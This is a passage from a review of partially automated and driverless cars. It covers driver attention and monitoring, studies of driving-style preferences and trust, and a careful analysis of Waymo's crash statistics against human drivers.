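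Some evidence compares control layouts, though not for style settings. In 2022, the Swedish car magazine *Vi Bilägare* timed drivers at 110 km/h as they did four sets of simple tasks, such as turning on the heated seat and changing the radio station. The tasks took 10 seconds in a 2005 Volvo with physical buttons and about 45 seconds in the slowest modern car. They took about 14 seconds in the fastest cars with touchscreens, so the design of the menus mattered as well as the type of control.

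Voice control lets the driver keep her eyes on the road, but it still takes attention. In 2020, the British transport laboratory TRL tested drivers in a simulator while they used Apple CarPlay and Android Auto, which show phone apps on a car's screen. Touch control lengthened their reaction times by more than half, and voice control by about a third. The least distracting way to set the driving style is probably to do it before driving off, with a control that the driver can feel without looking and that has a few positions she can remember.

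### Where supervising drivers look

A person driving by hand has to look ahead to steer. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) explains that automatic steering breaks the link between where drivers look and how they move their hands. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* (2025) reviews the evidence on hands-off supervised driving and reports that drivers' gaze becomes more scattered, and that they spend less time looking at the centre of the road and look less often at places that matter for safety.

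MIT's AgeLab has recorded where people look when they drive their own cars. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* describes 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing motorways. Immediately after they switched on Autopilot, Tesla's older supervised system, their glances downwards and towards the centre screen "increased above 18%", and the proportion of driving with no hands on the wheel rose by 32 per cent.

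Fatigue does not easily explain such an immediate change. In classic work on vigilance in the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth showed that people watching for rare signals miss more of them as a session goes on. That may happen on long drives too, but these owners looked away more from the start, which suggests that they had handed part of the job to the car.

MIT researchers examined 290 cases where drivers switched Autopilot off themselves without an emergency. According to a passage quoted by ScienceAlert, the drivers' extra looks away from the road before they took over "were not compensated by longer glances ahead".

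In the Super Cruise study, drivers also looked at the road less just after the system switched itself off, when they had become responsible for steering. The share of glances at the road fell from 83 to 68 per cent. One likely reason is that drivers looked at the instruments to find out what had happened, which would make this a problem of communication more than of laziness.

In a simulator study, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), people looked at the speedometer less often under automation than when driving by hand. This is reasonable if the car keeps to a speed the driver has chosen, but it is a problem if her profile leaves the speed to the software, as in current American Teslas.

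Drivers do not always look away more as they gain experience. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026), people looked away from the road about 20 per cent of the time in each of five drives with an urban supervised system, with no significant change between drives. Those who encountered the system's limits looked at the instrument cluster more than the others, but their total time looking away from the road was no different. Five drives may be too few for habits to form, and city traffic may hold drivers' attention better than a motorway.

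### What drivers do with the time

According to a review cited in *Buzz Buzz* (2026), people do other things while a car drives because supervising it is monotonous, boring and passive. Reagan and colleagues measured how often this happens. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organization funded by car insurers, ran the study with the MIT AgeLab.

The participants could drive by hand, use adaptive cruise control alone, or use Volvo's Pilot Assist, which adds lane centring and requires hands on the wheel. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so Reagan and colleagues analysed the drivers in three groups. The table shows what share of the time the drivers were using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming or handling objects.

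| Group | Weeks | By hand | Adaptive cruise control | Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates, 10 drivers | 1–2 | 12.1% | 7.6% | 5.7% |
| | 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.8% | 18.8% |
| After one update, 10 drivers | 1–2 | 12.8% | 14.7% | 7.4% |
| | 3–4 | 9.6% | 16.3% | 24.7% |
| After both updates, 9 drivers | 1–2 | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% |
| | 3–4 | 18.7% | 17.9% | 33.7% |

In their first two weeks, the drivers in the first two groups spent less of their time on other tasks when using Pilot Assist than when driving by hand, but in the last two weeks they spent more. The drivers who had both updates spent about a third of their time with Pilot Assist on other tasks throughout the month.

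IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) says that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. But for all the activities combined, the difference between Pilot Assist and manual driving was statistically significant in only two of the six comparisons: the last two weeks for the group with one update, and the first two weeks for the group with both.

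Some of the percentages also come from very little driving. In the last two weeks, the group with one update used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours, so its 24.7 per cent represents about nine minutes of activities such as eating and grooming. The group with both updates used it for 7.9 hours in the same period, which makes its figure more reliable.

That group also drove more on motorways than the others, and its training emphasized the system's benefits, while the other groups' training emphasized its limits. Reagan and colleagues therefore could not tell how much the software updates contributed. Drivers also chose when to switch the system on, and some may have done so because they wanted to eat or pick up the phone, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the distraction the automation caused.

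Adaptive cruise control alone had less consistent effects. An earlier paper, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, found that ten Volvo drivers were no more disengaged with it than when driving by hand, and sometimes less. In the later study, the group with one update was significantly more distracted with adaptive cruise control in the last two weeks, while the group before the updates was less distracted with it throughout. Automatic steering may matter more than automatic speed control because a person who still has to steer can't look away for long.

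Survey responses are consistent with the recordings. In *Habits attitudes and expectations of regular users of partial driving* (2024), about 600 regular users of supervised systems from General Motors, Nissan and Tesla said they were more likely to do other things when the system was on. People may misjudge or play down their distraction, but they have little reason to exaggerate it.

### How driver monitoring works

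Most supervised systems check whether the driver is paying attention. Some measure the small forces her hands exert on the steering wheel, some detect touch, and others use a camera to follow her head or eyes. If these signs of attention stop for too long, the car reminds her to pay attention, then does so more insistently if she does not respond.

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, describe how this worked in the 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot, which at the time relied on force at the steering wheel:

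1. The screen shows a small picture of hands on a wheel, a flashing blue light and a message asking the driver to turn the wheel slightly.
2. If she does not respond, the hands turn red and the car sounds a tone.
3. The car sounds two tones.
4. The car sounds a continuous tone, slows down and refuses to switch Autopilot on again for the rest of the trip.

The first stage of Tesla's alerts was silent and could last about 15 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a driver looking at her phone could travel 450 metres before hearing an alert. Some alerts escalated sooner, and Tesla has since changed its monitoring.

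Mueller and colleagues gave cars with Autopilot to 14 people for a month each. None had used a supervised driving system before. They drove about 19,600 kilometres with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, about one every 5 kilometres. All but 72 of the reminders ended at the first stage, which is silent.

Between the first and fourth weeks, as drivers learned how the reminders worked, reminders that ended at the first stage became 26 per cent more frequent per mile and those that escalated became 64 per cent less frequent. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers spent looking away from both the road and the screen rose by 9 percentage points, and the share they spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 points. They also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that if drivers are trained to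 think attention means nudging the wheel, they will do exactly that.

These figures describe only the seconds around reminders, so they don't show how attentive the drivers were over whole trips. A driver who holds the wheel properly and watches the road may rarely appear in them. It is also hard to say whether several short lapses are better or worse than one long one. A shorter lapse gives a hazard less time to develop unseen, but if lapses come often enough, the driver may never regain a good picture of the traffic before the next one.

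The sensor was also a poor measure of whether drivers had their hands on the wheel. In about half the cases where the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel when the reminder began, but it was not turning the wheel enough for the sensor to detect. In 126 cases, drivers stopped the reminder with a knee or another part of the body.

In 554 cases, or 14 per cent, drivers used the scroll wheels on the steering wheel, which also controlled speed and following distance. Autopilot accepted this as a sign of attention. A driver could therefore satisfy the monitoring by changing a setting without looking up, so an adjustment to the driving style does not show that the driver is watching the road.

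The reminders drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Before a first-stage reminder, drivers spent 77 per cent of their time looking at the road, windows and mirrors. During the reminder, this fell to 56 per cent, while time looking at the centre screen rose from 12 to 32 per cent. The reminder got drivers to put their hands back on the wheel, but afterwards they looked at the road 74 per cent of the time, slightly less than before.

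Locking drivers out of the system, the most severe measure, may work better. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, and the threat of losing the system gives drivers a clear reason to respond. But 12 of the 16 lockouts involved the same driver, so the decline mostly reflects one person's learning.

A camera checks attention more directly because it can detect that a driver is looking at a phone while her hand rests on the wheel. Super Cruise uses one to track which way the driver's head is facing. Drivers directed 83 per cent of their glances at the road before the system switched itself off, which is encouraging, but all 14 drivers had the camera, so the study can't show how much the camera contributed.

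Even a perfect camera can detect only where a driver is looking. ETSC's *Briefing* (2026) objects that a driver can stay "visually engaged", as UN rules require, while thinking about something else, especially if she believes the car is driving well enough. Mueller and colleagues likewise say that no system on the market can determine what a driver is thinking.

Another approach is to give the driver something to do. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* compares systems that stay on when the driver adjusts the steering, such as Ford's BlueCruise, with systems that stop centring the car in its lane when she does, such as Tesla's Autopilot. It relies on self-reported behaviour from an online survey of 1,260 owners. Allowing manual steering resembles the shared steering wheel described earlier, which keeps the driver physically involved.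 A slider does this much less, because she can leave it alone for the whole trip.

### Does less work leave more attention for the road?

Makers of supervised systems can argue that a driver who no longer has to hold a lane and a distance has more attention left for hazards. Some evidence supports this. The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* used a detection response task, in which people react to a simple signal while driving. Their responses suggested a higher workload with a supervised system than without automation, and the foundation suggests they may have paid more attention to the road. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* cites an experiment in which automatic steering led people to look further ahead. Two of the three Volvo groups were less occupied with other things in their first two weeks with Pilot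 Assist.

The AAA Foundation's result can also count against the claim that the car needs little of the driver's attention. If supervising a car is more work than driving it, the automation has not saved the driver any mental effort. The extra effort might also have gone into understanding the system instead of watching the road, and a response task can't distinguish between the two. In the steering experiment, people who looked further ahead drove less steadily after they took over, so looking further ahead did not leave them better prepared.

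The argument against the makers is that drivers turn their freed attention to whatever interests them most. On a quiet motorway, that is often a phone. Most of the evidence that drivers pay more attention comes from experiments and first encounters, when people know researchers are watching them or are still wary of the system. Much of the evidence that they pay less comes from owners and from people who had a car for a month. These drivers are more like the people who will use a style setting every day, so their behaviour is the better guide, even though the samples are small and the drivers were also being recorded by cameras.

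None of these studies varied the style setting. A car that drives as its owner would might help her concentrate on the road by removing small annoyances, or it might give her less reason to watch the road. To find out, researchers could give similar drivers the same supervised car with and without a style setting, and compare their glances and reactions to rare hazards over several weeks. Counting interventions would not be enough, because a driver may leave the controls alone whether she is watching closely or has stopped watching.

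### When no one has to watch

Attention demand is very different at Level 3, where the car does the watching and the woman could look away until it alerted her to take over. If that happened every 20 minutes and each takeover occupied her for 30 seconds, her attention demand would be 30 / (30 + 1,200), or 2.4 per cent. The demand would be concentrated in those 30 seconds, when she would have to work out an unfamiliar situation quickly.

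In driverless operation, a passenger who spends 3 seconds choosing a style at the start of a 20-minute trip has to pay attention for about 0.25% of the trip. She can use a touchscreen, type a sentence or change her mind ten times, because a long look away from the road endangers no one. Liu and colleagues' claim that their slider demands little attention would then be true, but nearly all of the reduction would come from the system no longer needing her to watch the road.

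## How a style setting affects comfort, trust and takeovers

A driver who likes the way her car drives has less reason to take over. Carmakers care about this because drivers may switch off a system that annoys them. In a car that she must supervise, however, being comfortable with its driving may also lead her to stop watching the road.

### Trust that matches the car's abilities

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, such as a machine, will help a person achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust, or more trust than the machine's abilities justify, leads people to rely on the machine when they shouldn't. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a faulty navigation system and drifted off course for 24 hours before running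 aground. Distrust, or less trust than those abilities justify, leads people to reject useful help, as some paper mill operators did with automatic controllers.

More trust therefore helps only drivers who trusted the system too little. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, point out that a driver who distrusts a good system loses its benefits, while one who overtrusts it endangers herself and other road users. A supervising driver has to catch the system's mistakes, so she needs to trust it enough to leave it on but not so much that she stops checking it.

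A style setting can make trust harder to calibrate. With a closer gap, the car detects other vehicles as well as before, but the driver has less time to correct a mistake. She should therefore trust the car slightly less, yet she may trust it more if she enjoys the brisker driving.

A driver needs what Lee and See call "resolution", the skill of adjusting her trust to small differences in the car's ability. They also describe functional specificity, which means trusting some functions or modes more than others. A driver with both might trust her car's lane-keeping at any setting but its overtaking only at the calmer ones.

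### What people report and what they do

Questionnaires measure trust as an attitude. Lee and See distinguish it from reliance, which is a behaviour, because reliance depends on more than trust. A driver may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or find that using it isn't worth the effort.

Behaviour is also an imperfect measure of trust. A driver who brakes may distrust the car, but one who presses the accelerator may think it safe and just too slow. A driver may look away because she trusts the car or because her phone rang. To judge whether trust is calibrated, researchers need both ratings and behaviour, along with a record of how the car was performing at the time. Behaviour matters more for safety, because a driver who rates her trust at 5 out of 5 may still watch the road as she should.

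### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Chandrayee Basu and colleagues asked 15 students to drive a simulated route. In a later session, the students rode through some of the same traffic situations in an automated car that drove in four styles: aggressive, defensive, the student's own and another participant's. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recorded driving so that students would not recognise their own by its quirks.

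The students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own, but most believed they had picked their own. Across the four tasks, 80 to 93 per cent preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, but 46 to 67 per cent were wrong about which style that was. The defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated at 0.86 with that of the style they believed was theirs, which correlated at only 0.40 with that of their actual style.

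People may assume they drive the way they like to be driven, or they may have a flattering view of their own driving and look for a car that matches it. Either way, recordings of someone's driving are a poor guide to how that person wants to be driven, which is a problem for systems such as Drive My Way that learn to copy a driver.

When Basu and colleagues looked at the four tasks separately, the difference was significant on only two. On another task, changing lanes behind a slowing car, the students' average choice was more aggressive than their own driving, partly because several had driven more cautiously than the defensive car. The simulator didn't move, so the students couldn't feel hard braking or fast cornering.

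*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) tested four driving styles on simulated rural roads, including one that imitated the participant's own driving. The styles differed in the car's position in its lane, including when another vehicle approached, and participants preferred a more passive one. Many found the styles hard to tell apart, and 20 per cent could not detect any difference. Participants' ratings of how relaxed they felt still differed significantly between styles, so a style can affect comfort even when people can't say what has changed.

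By contrast, *Identification of Adaptive Driving Style Preference through Implicit Inputs* (Zheng, Akash and colleagues, 2022) summarises a 2016 study in which many drivers preferred a style that matched their own, although 30 per cent preferred the opposite. In a 2018 study, younger drivers felt more comfortable with a familiar style and older drivers with an unfamiliar one. Chen, Huang and Zhang surveyed 204 people for *The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust* and found that the effect of a car's style on trust depended on whether the respondent was a careful or an aggressive driver.

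These studies are hard to compare because they used different manoeuvres and often placed people in a passenger seat or a simulator. Cautious styles do well fairly often, but not with everyone.

### What people choose when they have the controls

Trende, Krefting and colleagues (2023) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested two touchscreen interfaces for adjusting a car's driving style while it drives. Their study, *Investigation of Graphical User Interfaces for Online Driving Style Customization*, used a simulator built around a real Volkswagen Golf on a moving platform. The simulated car was highly automated, so participants could look at the screen without supervising the road. The simple interface let them set speed, following gap and sideways acceleration when overtaking. The detailed one also let them set how far behind a slower car to start overtaking and how far ahead of it to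 move back in.

Eleven people drove for 15 minutes with each interface. They could start from a defensive, relaxed or sporty preset, and all chose "relaxed". The table compares the presets with the average final settings.

| Setting | Defensive | Relaxed | Sport | Final, simple interface | Final, detailed interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time gap when following | 2.0 s | 1.6 s | 1.0 s | 1.8 s | 1.6 s |
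| Sideways acceleration (no unit given) | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.67 | 1.72 | 1.67 |
| Time gap when starting to overtake | 3.5 s | 2.8 s | 2.0 s | Not adjustable | 3.4 s |
| Distance before moving back in | 30 m | 20 m | 10 m | Not adjustable | 15 m |

Trende and colleagues suggest that participants felt the initial settings weren't safe enough, but the table only partly supports this. On average, participants pulled out earlier, as a defensive driver would, but they changed lanes at least as sharply as the sporty preset and moved back in sooner than the relaxed preset. A slider that runs from cautious to aggressive, like the one in STAGE, couldn't produce this combination.

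Eight of the eleven participants settled on a setting with each interface, by a lenient test that counted a participant as settled if their last changes came, on average, more than two minutes before the end of the drive. With the detailed interface, people made about 18 adjustments to the four settings in the table, or one every 50 seconds. Some of this was exploration of an unfamiliar interface, but a supervising driver couldn't safely use a touchscreen that often.

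The participants also gave an average rating of 4.38 out of 5 when asked whether such interfaces would support the driver. The rating is favourable, but it doesn't measure comfort or calibrated trust. Ten of the eleven preferred the detailed interface, and its trust score was about 0.3 points higher. But everyone used it second, so familiarity with the car may explain part of the difference.

In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), a later study involving two of the same researchers, 14 people drove a simulated motorway by hand and then adjusted an automated car until it drove acceptably. The automated car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had, kept closer to the middle of the lane and left longer gaps.

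The longer gaps and lower speeds agree with Basu and colleagues' main result. The other two differences are weaker evidence of preference, because software usually holds a lane more steadily than a person, and the interface had no control for lane position. Shah and colleagues also report that people's automated styles were often "inversely related" to their manual ones, but this may not mean that the fastest drivers chose the slowest cars. For example, one person might drive at 30 metres per second and set the car to 27, while another drives at 32 and sets it to 29. If researchers compare all four speeds with their average of 29.5, both people are above it when driving by hand and below it in the automated car. Their manual and automated styles then count as opposite, even though the faster driver also chose the faster car. Shah and colleagues do not say whether their averages combined manual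 and automated driving.

People who want a car to drive more calmly than they do may still want it to go faster than the manufacturer's settings allow for. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) studied 17 Porsche employees on their commutes. The cars controlled speed, obeyed speed limits and slowed for bends, while the drivers steered. When drivers changed the speed on a straight road by preference, they raised it 85 per cent of the time. They were driving Porsches and knew the road and the system well, so other drivers might be less impatient. Even in this group, two drivers never raised the set speed above the limit, and only three ever used the lever to set it below.

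### Predicting preferences and takeovers

Zheng and colleagues, most of whom work at Honda or San José State University, studied how preferences change during a drive. Thirty-six people supervised a simulated Level 2 car in a city, and the researchers analysed the 28 with complete data. The car had four styles, ranging from highly defensive, at 11 metres per second (40 km/h), to highly aggressive, at 14 (50 km/h). The highly aggressive style could accelerate five times as hard and brake four times as hard as the highly defensive one.

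Each participant took six automated drives. In two, the driving style stayed fixed. In another two, it changed when the participant asked for more defensive or more aggressive driving. In the remaining two, it changed with the participant's trust. After each event, such as a pedestrian crossing, participants rated the change in their trust from −2 to +2. The car became more aggressive when the total of these ratings reached +2 and more defensive when it reached −2. Participants could press either pedal whenever they felt unsafe or uncomfortable, and the car resumed control two seconds after they let go.

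People wanted no change in 71 per cent of the 932 answers about style, a more defensive car in 22 per cent and a more aggressive one in 8 per cent. Those whose trust had just risen tended to want more aggressive driving, and those whose trust had fallen tended to want more defensive driving. This doesn't show that trust causes the preference, because a car that brakes late for a pedestrian could both lower trust and make people want gentler driving.

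Zheng and colleagues then trained software to predict the answers of people who were not in its training data. It used gaze, grip, heart rate, pedal movements, the current style and other measurements, and was right 76 per cent of the time, or 77 per cent with an estimate of the person's trust added. Always predicting "no change" would have been right 71 per cent of the time, only a few points less. The software scored between 0.73 and 0.87 on a measure better suited to such uneven answers, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The measurements therefore contain some information about preference, but a car that changed its style based on these predictions would often be wrong.

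Sajedinia, Akash and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*, an overlapping team, used mixed-effects models to predict both preferences and takeovers. In simplified form, such a model of preference could be

$$\text{preference}_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{trust}_{ij} + \beta_2\,\text{braking}_{ij} + \beta_3\,\text{aggressiveness}_{ij} + \beta_4\,\text{scenario}_{ij} + u_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

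where $i$ is the person and $j$ the event. Each $\beta$ gives the size of one effect, $u_i$ is the person's general leaning towards calm or brisk driving, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever remains unexplained. Without $u_i$, one person who always wants a calmer car could look like dozens of independent pieces of evidence.

A takeover either happens or doesn't, so a generalized version of the model predicts its odds. If the coefficient for trust were −0.7, for example, each extra point of trust would multiply the odds of a takeover by $e^{-0.7}$, or about one half.

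Sajedinia and colleagues found that trust played an important role in both preferences and takeovers. The scenario, the car's current aggressiveness and whether the person pressed the brake were among the main factors linked to preference. The link with braking is unsurprising, since braking already shows that the person wants the car to slow down. The link with the scenario fits the earlier evidence that no single slider position suits a driver everywhere.

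### Choosing a style or being given one

Setting the style slider herself could raise a driver's comfort and trust because the car then drives as she likes, or because she knows she chose how it drives. If only the match with her preference matters, the car could learn that preference and wouldn't need a slider. But if choosing also matters, she would be less comfortable with a car that chose the same setting itself, and would trust it less.

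To separate the effect of a driving style from the effect of believing one chose it, researchers could ask every participant to choose a style, then bring them all back a week later to ride in it. Half would be told that the car was using their choice, and half that the manufacturer had set the style. Any difference between the groups in trust, takeovers or glances would come from the belief in having chosen.

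None of the experiments above shows what choosing a style adds to having one that suits you. Everyone in the two DLR studies had the controls, so there was no group without them for comparison. Trende and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which 36 people reported more trust and comfort with a personalized automated car than with a standard one, but that difference could come from the match alone. The Honda experiment comes closer because it included both drives with a fixed style and drives in which the car followed requests. But the car that followed requests also ended up driving more like people wanted, so the experiment can't separate the effect of choosing from the effect of a better match.

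In a study by Basu and colleagues, participants strongly preferred the driving style they believed was their own, although nobody had chosen one. This hints that feeling a style is one's own may matter, but participants may equally have liked a style first and then decided it must be theirs. According to *Identifying Preferred Driving Styles of Automated Vehicles Through Drivers’ Feedback* (2025), little is known even about how drivers identify the style they prefer and communicate it to the car.

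### Fewer takeovers and less watching

The best evidence for the benefit comes from the Porsche commuters, who recorded a spoken reason for their interventions. Schwager and colleagues counted 3,335 interventions in 93 hours, or one every 1.7 minutes, including changes to the set speed. With each driver weighted equally, the reasons were:

| Reason | Share of interventions |
|---|---|
| Personal preference | 53.7% |
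| Traffic the system couldn't handle, such as red lights | 27.7% |
| Wrong sensor or map data | 12.3% |
| Other or unknown | 6.0% |

Drivers who intervened more often were less satisfied (correlation −0.60), and all 17 agreed that fewer interventions would make them more satisfied. The correlation doesn't establish that intervening lowered satisfaction, since drivers who already dislike a system may correct it more readily. But the learning system that the Porsche group later tested in a simulator reduced interventions and raised satisfaction, which supports the idea that a better match helps.

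A perfect match would have removed a little over half of the commuters' interventions, leaving one about every three and a half minutes. Most of the rest would have been for red lights, give-way situations and detection errors, where failing to act could cause a crash. The driver would go longer with nothing to correct, and a higher proportion of her interventions would be essential. She would also get less practice at taking over, and drivers tend to take over faster when they have done it recently.

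The evidence that a well-tuned car gets less supervision is indirect. The studies described in the last section found that drivers of supervised cars look away and pick up their phones, but those studies did not vary the driving style. In the Honda experiment, people who wanted a more aggressive car had been looking more at the sky and the lower part of the screens, which showed the car's interior, while those who wanted a more defensive car had been looking more at the road and other cars. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the first group's minds were wandering.

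This result needs caution because the researchers ran two tests on each of 89 measurements, so about nine tests would come out significant by chance alone at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Their tests also treated repeated answers from one person as independent. People who wanted more aggressive driving also kept their feet closer to the brake, which could mean they were ready to use it.

If the pattern is real, a driver is most likely to ask for smaller margins when she is paying least attention. A faster car might make her more alert, since Zheng and colleagues think people have to check the traffic more when the car drives aggressively. In that case, she would supervise the car better in a style she slightly dislikes than in one she enjoys.

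*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* suggests that people may grow comfortable with more aggressive styles as they come to trust the technology, so they may also raise the setting over time. After a month without incident, a driver would naturally trust the car more, but a month is too short to reveal much about failures that happen once a year. If the car became more aggressive whenever its driver's trust rose, as in two of the Honda drives, overtrust would lead directly to shorter gaps.

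Whether tuning helps or harms therefore depends heavily on which way the driver tunes. A driver who asks for a longer gap than she would keep herself, as the participants in the later DLR study did, has more time to recover from a moment's inattention. A shorter gap leaves her less time, and the risk grows further if she also watches less closely because she likes how the car now drives.

### When passengers or other drivers dislike the style

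Usually only one person controls the setting, but it affects everyone in the car. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they were not in control of the driving. Passengers are therefore likely to want a calmer style than the person who controls the setting, and can usually only ask for it.

Passengers can also find a car's behaviour unsettling even when they know it is safe. In *Driving Style*, a study of human-like and machine-like automated driving, one participant described a car that went straight through a junction without stopping to check. The participant knew that nothing was coming, but a human driver would have stopped. A car could give passengers a button that can only make the driving calmer. The driver and passengers would not need to agree on a style, and the driver would lose only a little time.

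People outside the car have fewer options, and the slider takes account only of the woman's comfort, not theirs. A driver who finds her car 25 metres behind him at 90 km/h can't tell whether she chose that gap, her software did, or she is driving by hand. He may move over, speed up or brake to warn her off, and braking uses up her one-second gap. A safety filter could enforce a minimum gap, but it would be based on what her brakes can manage, so he might still feel threatened at a distance from which her car could stop.

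## Crash evidence for manual, supervised and driverless driving

Crash records can show whether supervised or driverless cars crash less often than manually driven cars, but only if both groups drive on similar roads and both counts cover the same kinds of crash. Many published comparisons do not meet both conditions.

### The same roads

Suppose every car crashes once per million miles on motorways and four times per million miles in cities, no matter who or what is driving. One fleet does 90 per cent of its miles on motorways, and another does 40 per cent.

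| Fleet | Calculation | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 90% motorway, 10% city | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 | 1.3 |
| 40% motorway, 60% city | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 | 2.8 |

The two fleets are equally safe on each type of road, but the first fleet's overall crash rate is less than half the second's. Researchers can correct for this by comparing the fleets on each type of road separately, or by applying the same mix of roads to both. With half the miles on each type, both fleets have a crash rate of 2.5.

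Differences between real places can be even larger. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports that in the areas where it operates, human drivers on ordinary streets have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. If a company's cars had the same injury crash rate in Phoenix as human drivers there, the company could claim 71 per cent fewer injury crashes by comparing its cars with human drivers in San Francisco.

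### The same crashes, cars and drivers

Operators of driverless cars in the United States must report even minor contact that causes damage, while police records miss many crashes involving human drivers. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that about 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Comparing all reported driverless contacts with police-reported crashes by human drivers would therefore make driverless cars look worse than they are.

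Comparing crashes of different severity can have the opposite effect. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes, 1.61 crashes in which an airbag goes off and 0.21 crashes that cause serious injury or death per million miles. A fleet no safer than these drivers would appear 2.3 times as safe if its airbag crashes were compared with their injury crashes. If it also had the favourable mix of roads in the first example, it would appear about five times as safe.

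A crash rate depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles driven. A company that counts its own crashed cars should compare its rate with the 3.3 figure.

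The human average also includes drunk, tired and inexperienced drivers, many of them in old cars without automatic emergency braking. It is the right comparison for a city that wants to know whether a new technology makes its streets safer. The woman on the motorway is sober and her car is new, so she needs a comparison with drivers like her. That comparison is hard to make from crash records, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. Waymo's 2022 study of reconstructed fatal crashes used a simulated attentive driver instead. The simulated driver avoided 62.5 per cent of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75 per cent, a much smaller advantage than Waymo has over drivers in general.

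### Waymo's record

Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and covers 56.7 million driverless miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes and 96 per cent fewer crashes at junctions. The serious-injury figure is imprecise because it is based on few crashes. Human drivers would have had roughly 12 over that distance, so an 85 per cent reduction means Waymo had about two. The true reduction could plausibly have been anywhere from about 40 to 98 per cent.

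By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes. The intervals are approximate and are calculated as if the human crash rate were known exactly, so they cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
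|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag goes off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance, but errors in the human figures might explain part of them. Waymo raised the human rate for injury crashes to account for those not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. A driverless car on its way to a customer also has nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has a driver. Neither problem much affects the airbag figures, which also show an 82 per cent reduction.

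Waymo adjusts human crash rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, though crash rates are generally higher late at night. It also leaves a crash out of the serious-injury count until it obtains the police report, so the figure of three could rise. If that figure doubled to six, the reduction would still be about 90 per cent.

The reduction varies with the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected from human drivers, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, at 48 per cent (88 instead of 169). Rear-end crashes made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but a sixth of those expected from human drivers. The rear-end totals include both crashes in which a Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead and those in which another driver hit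 the Waymo car from behind. A style setting could affect both, because a short following distance makes the first kind more likely and hesitant braking may contribute to the second.

An overly cautious car can cause a crash without being hit, for example if it stops abruptly and the drivers behind it swerve into each other. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records don't list untouched vehicles either. This treats both sides of the comparison equally, but it leaves out one possible harm of cautious driving.

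The results apply to ordinary streets in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. None of these places gets much snow, and the comparison excludes motorways, so the results don't cover trips like the woman's. The results for the smaller areas are also less certain than they look. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes in the Atlanta area, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, so a fleet that was no safer could have had none by luck.

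Waymo's own staff did the analysis, but outsiders can check much of it because Waymo publishes its mileage and the identifying numbers of the crash reports it used. David Zuby of IIHS, whose praise Waymo displays on its site, commends this openness, not the results. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a frequent critic of the industry, has argued that claims about deaths need far more driving than claims about injuries. Americans have about 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, 271 million miles would bring three or four deaths, so even a fleet with none would be barely distinguishable from the average.

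Insurance claims provide a partly separate check. In a study with Waymo, the reinsurer Swiss Re found that over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving recent cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so the age of other people's cars explains little of Waymo's advantage.

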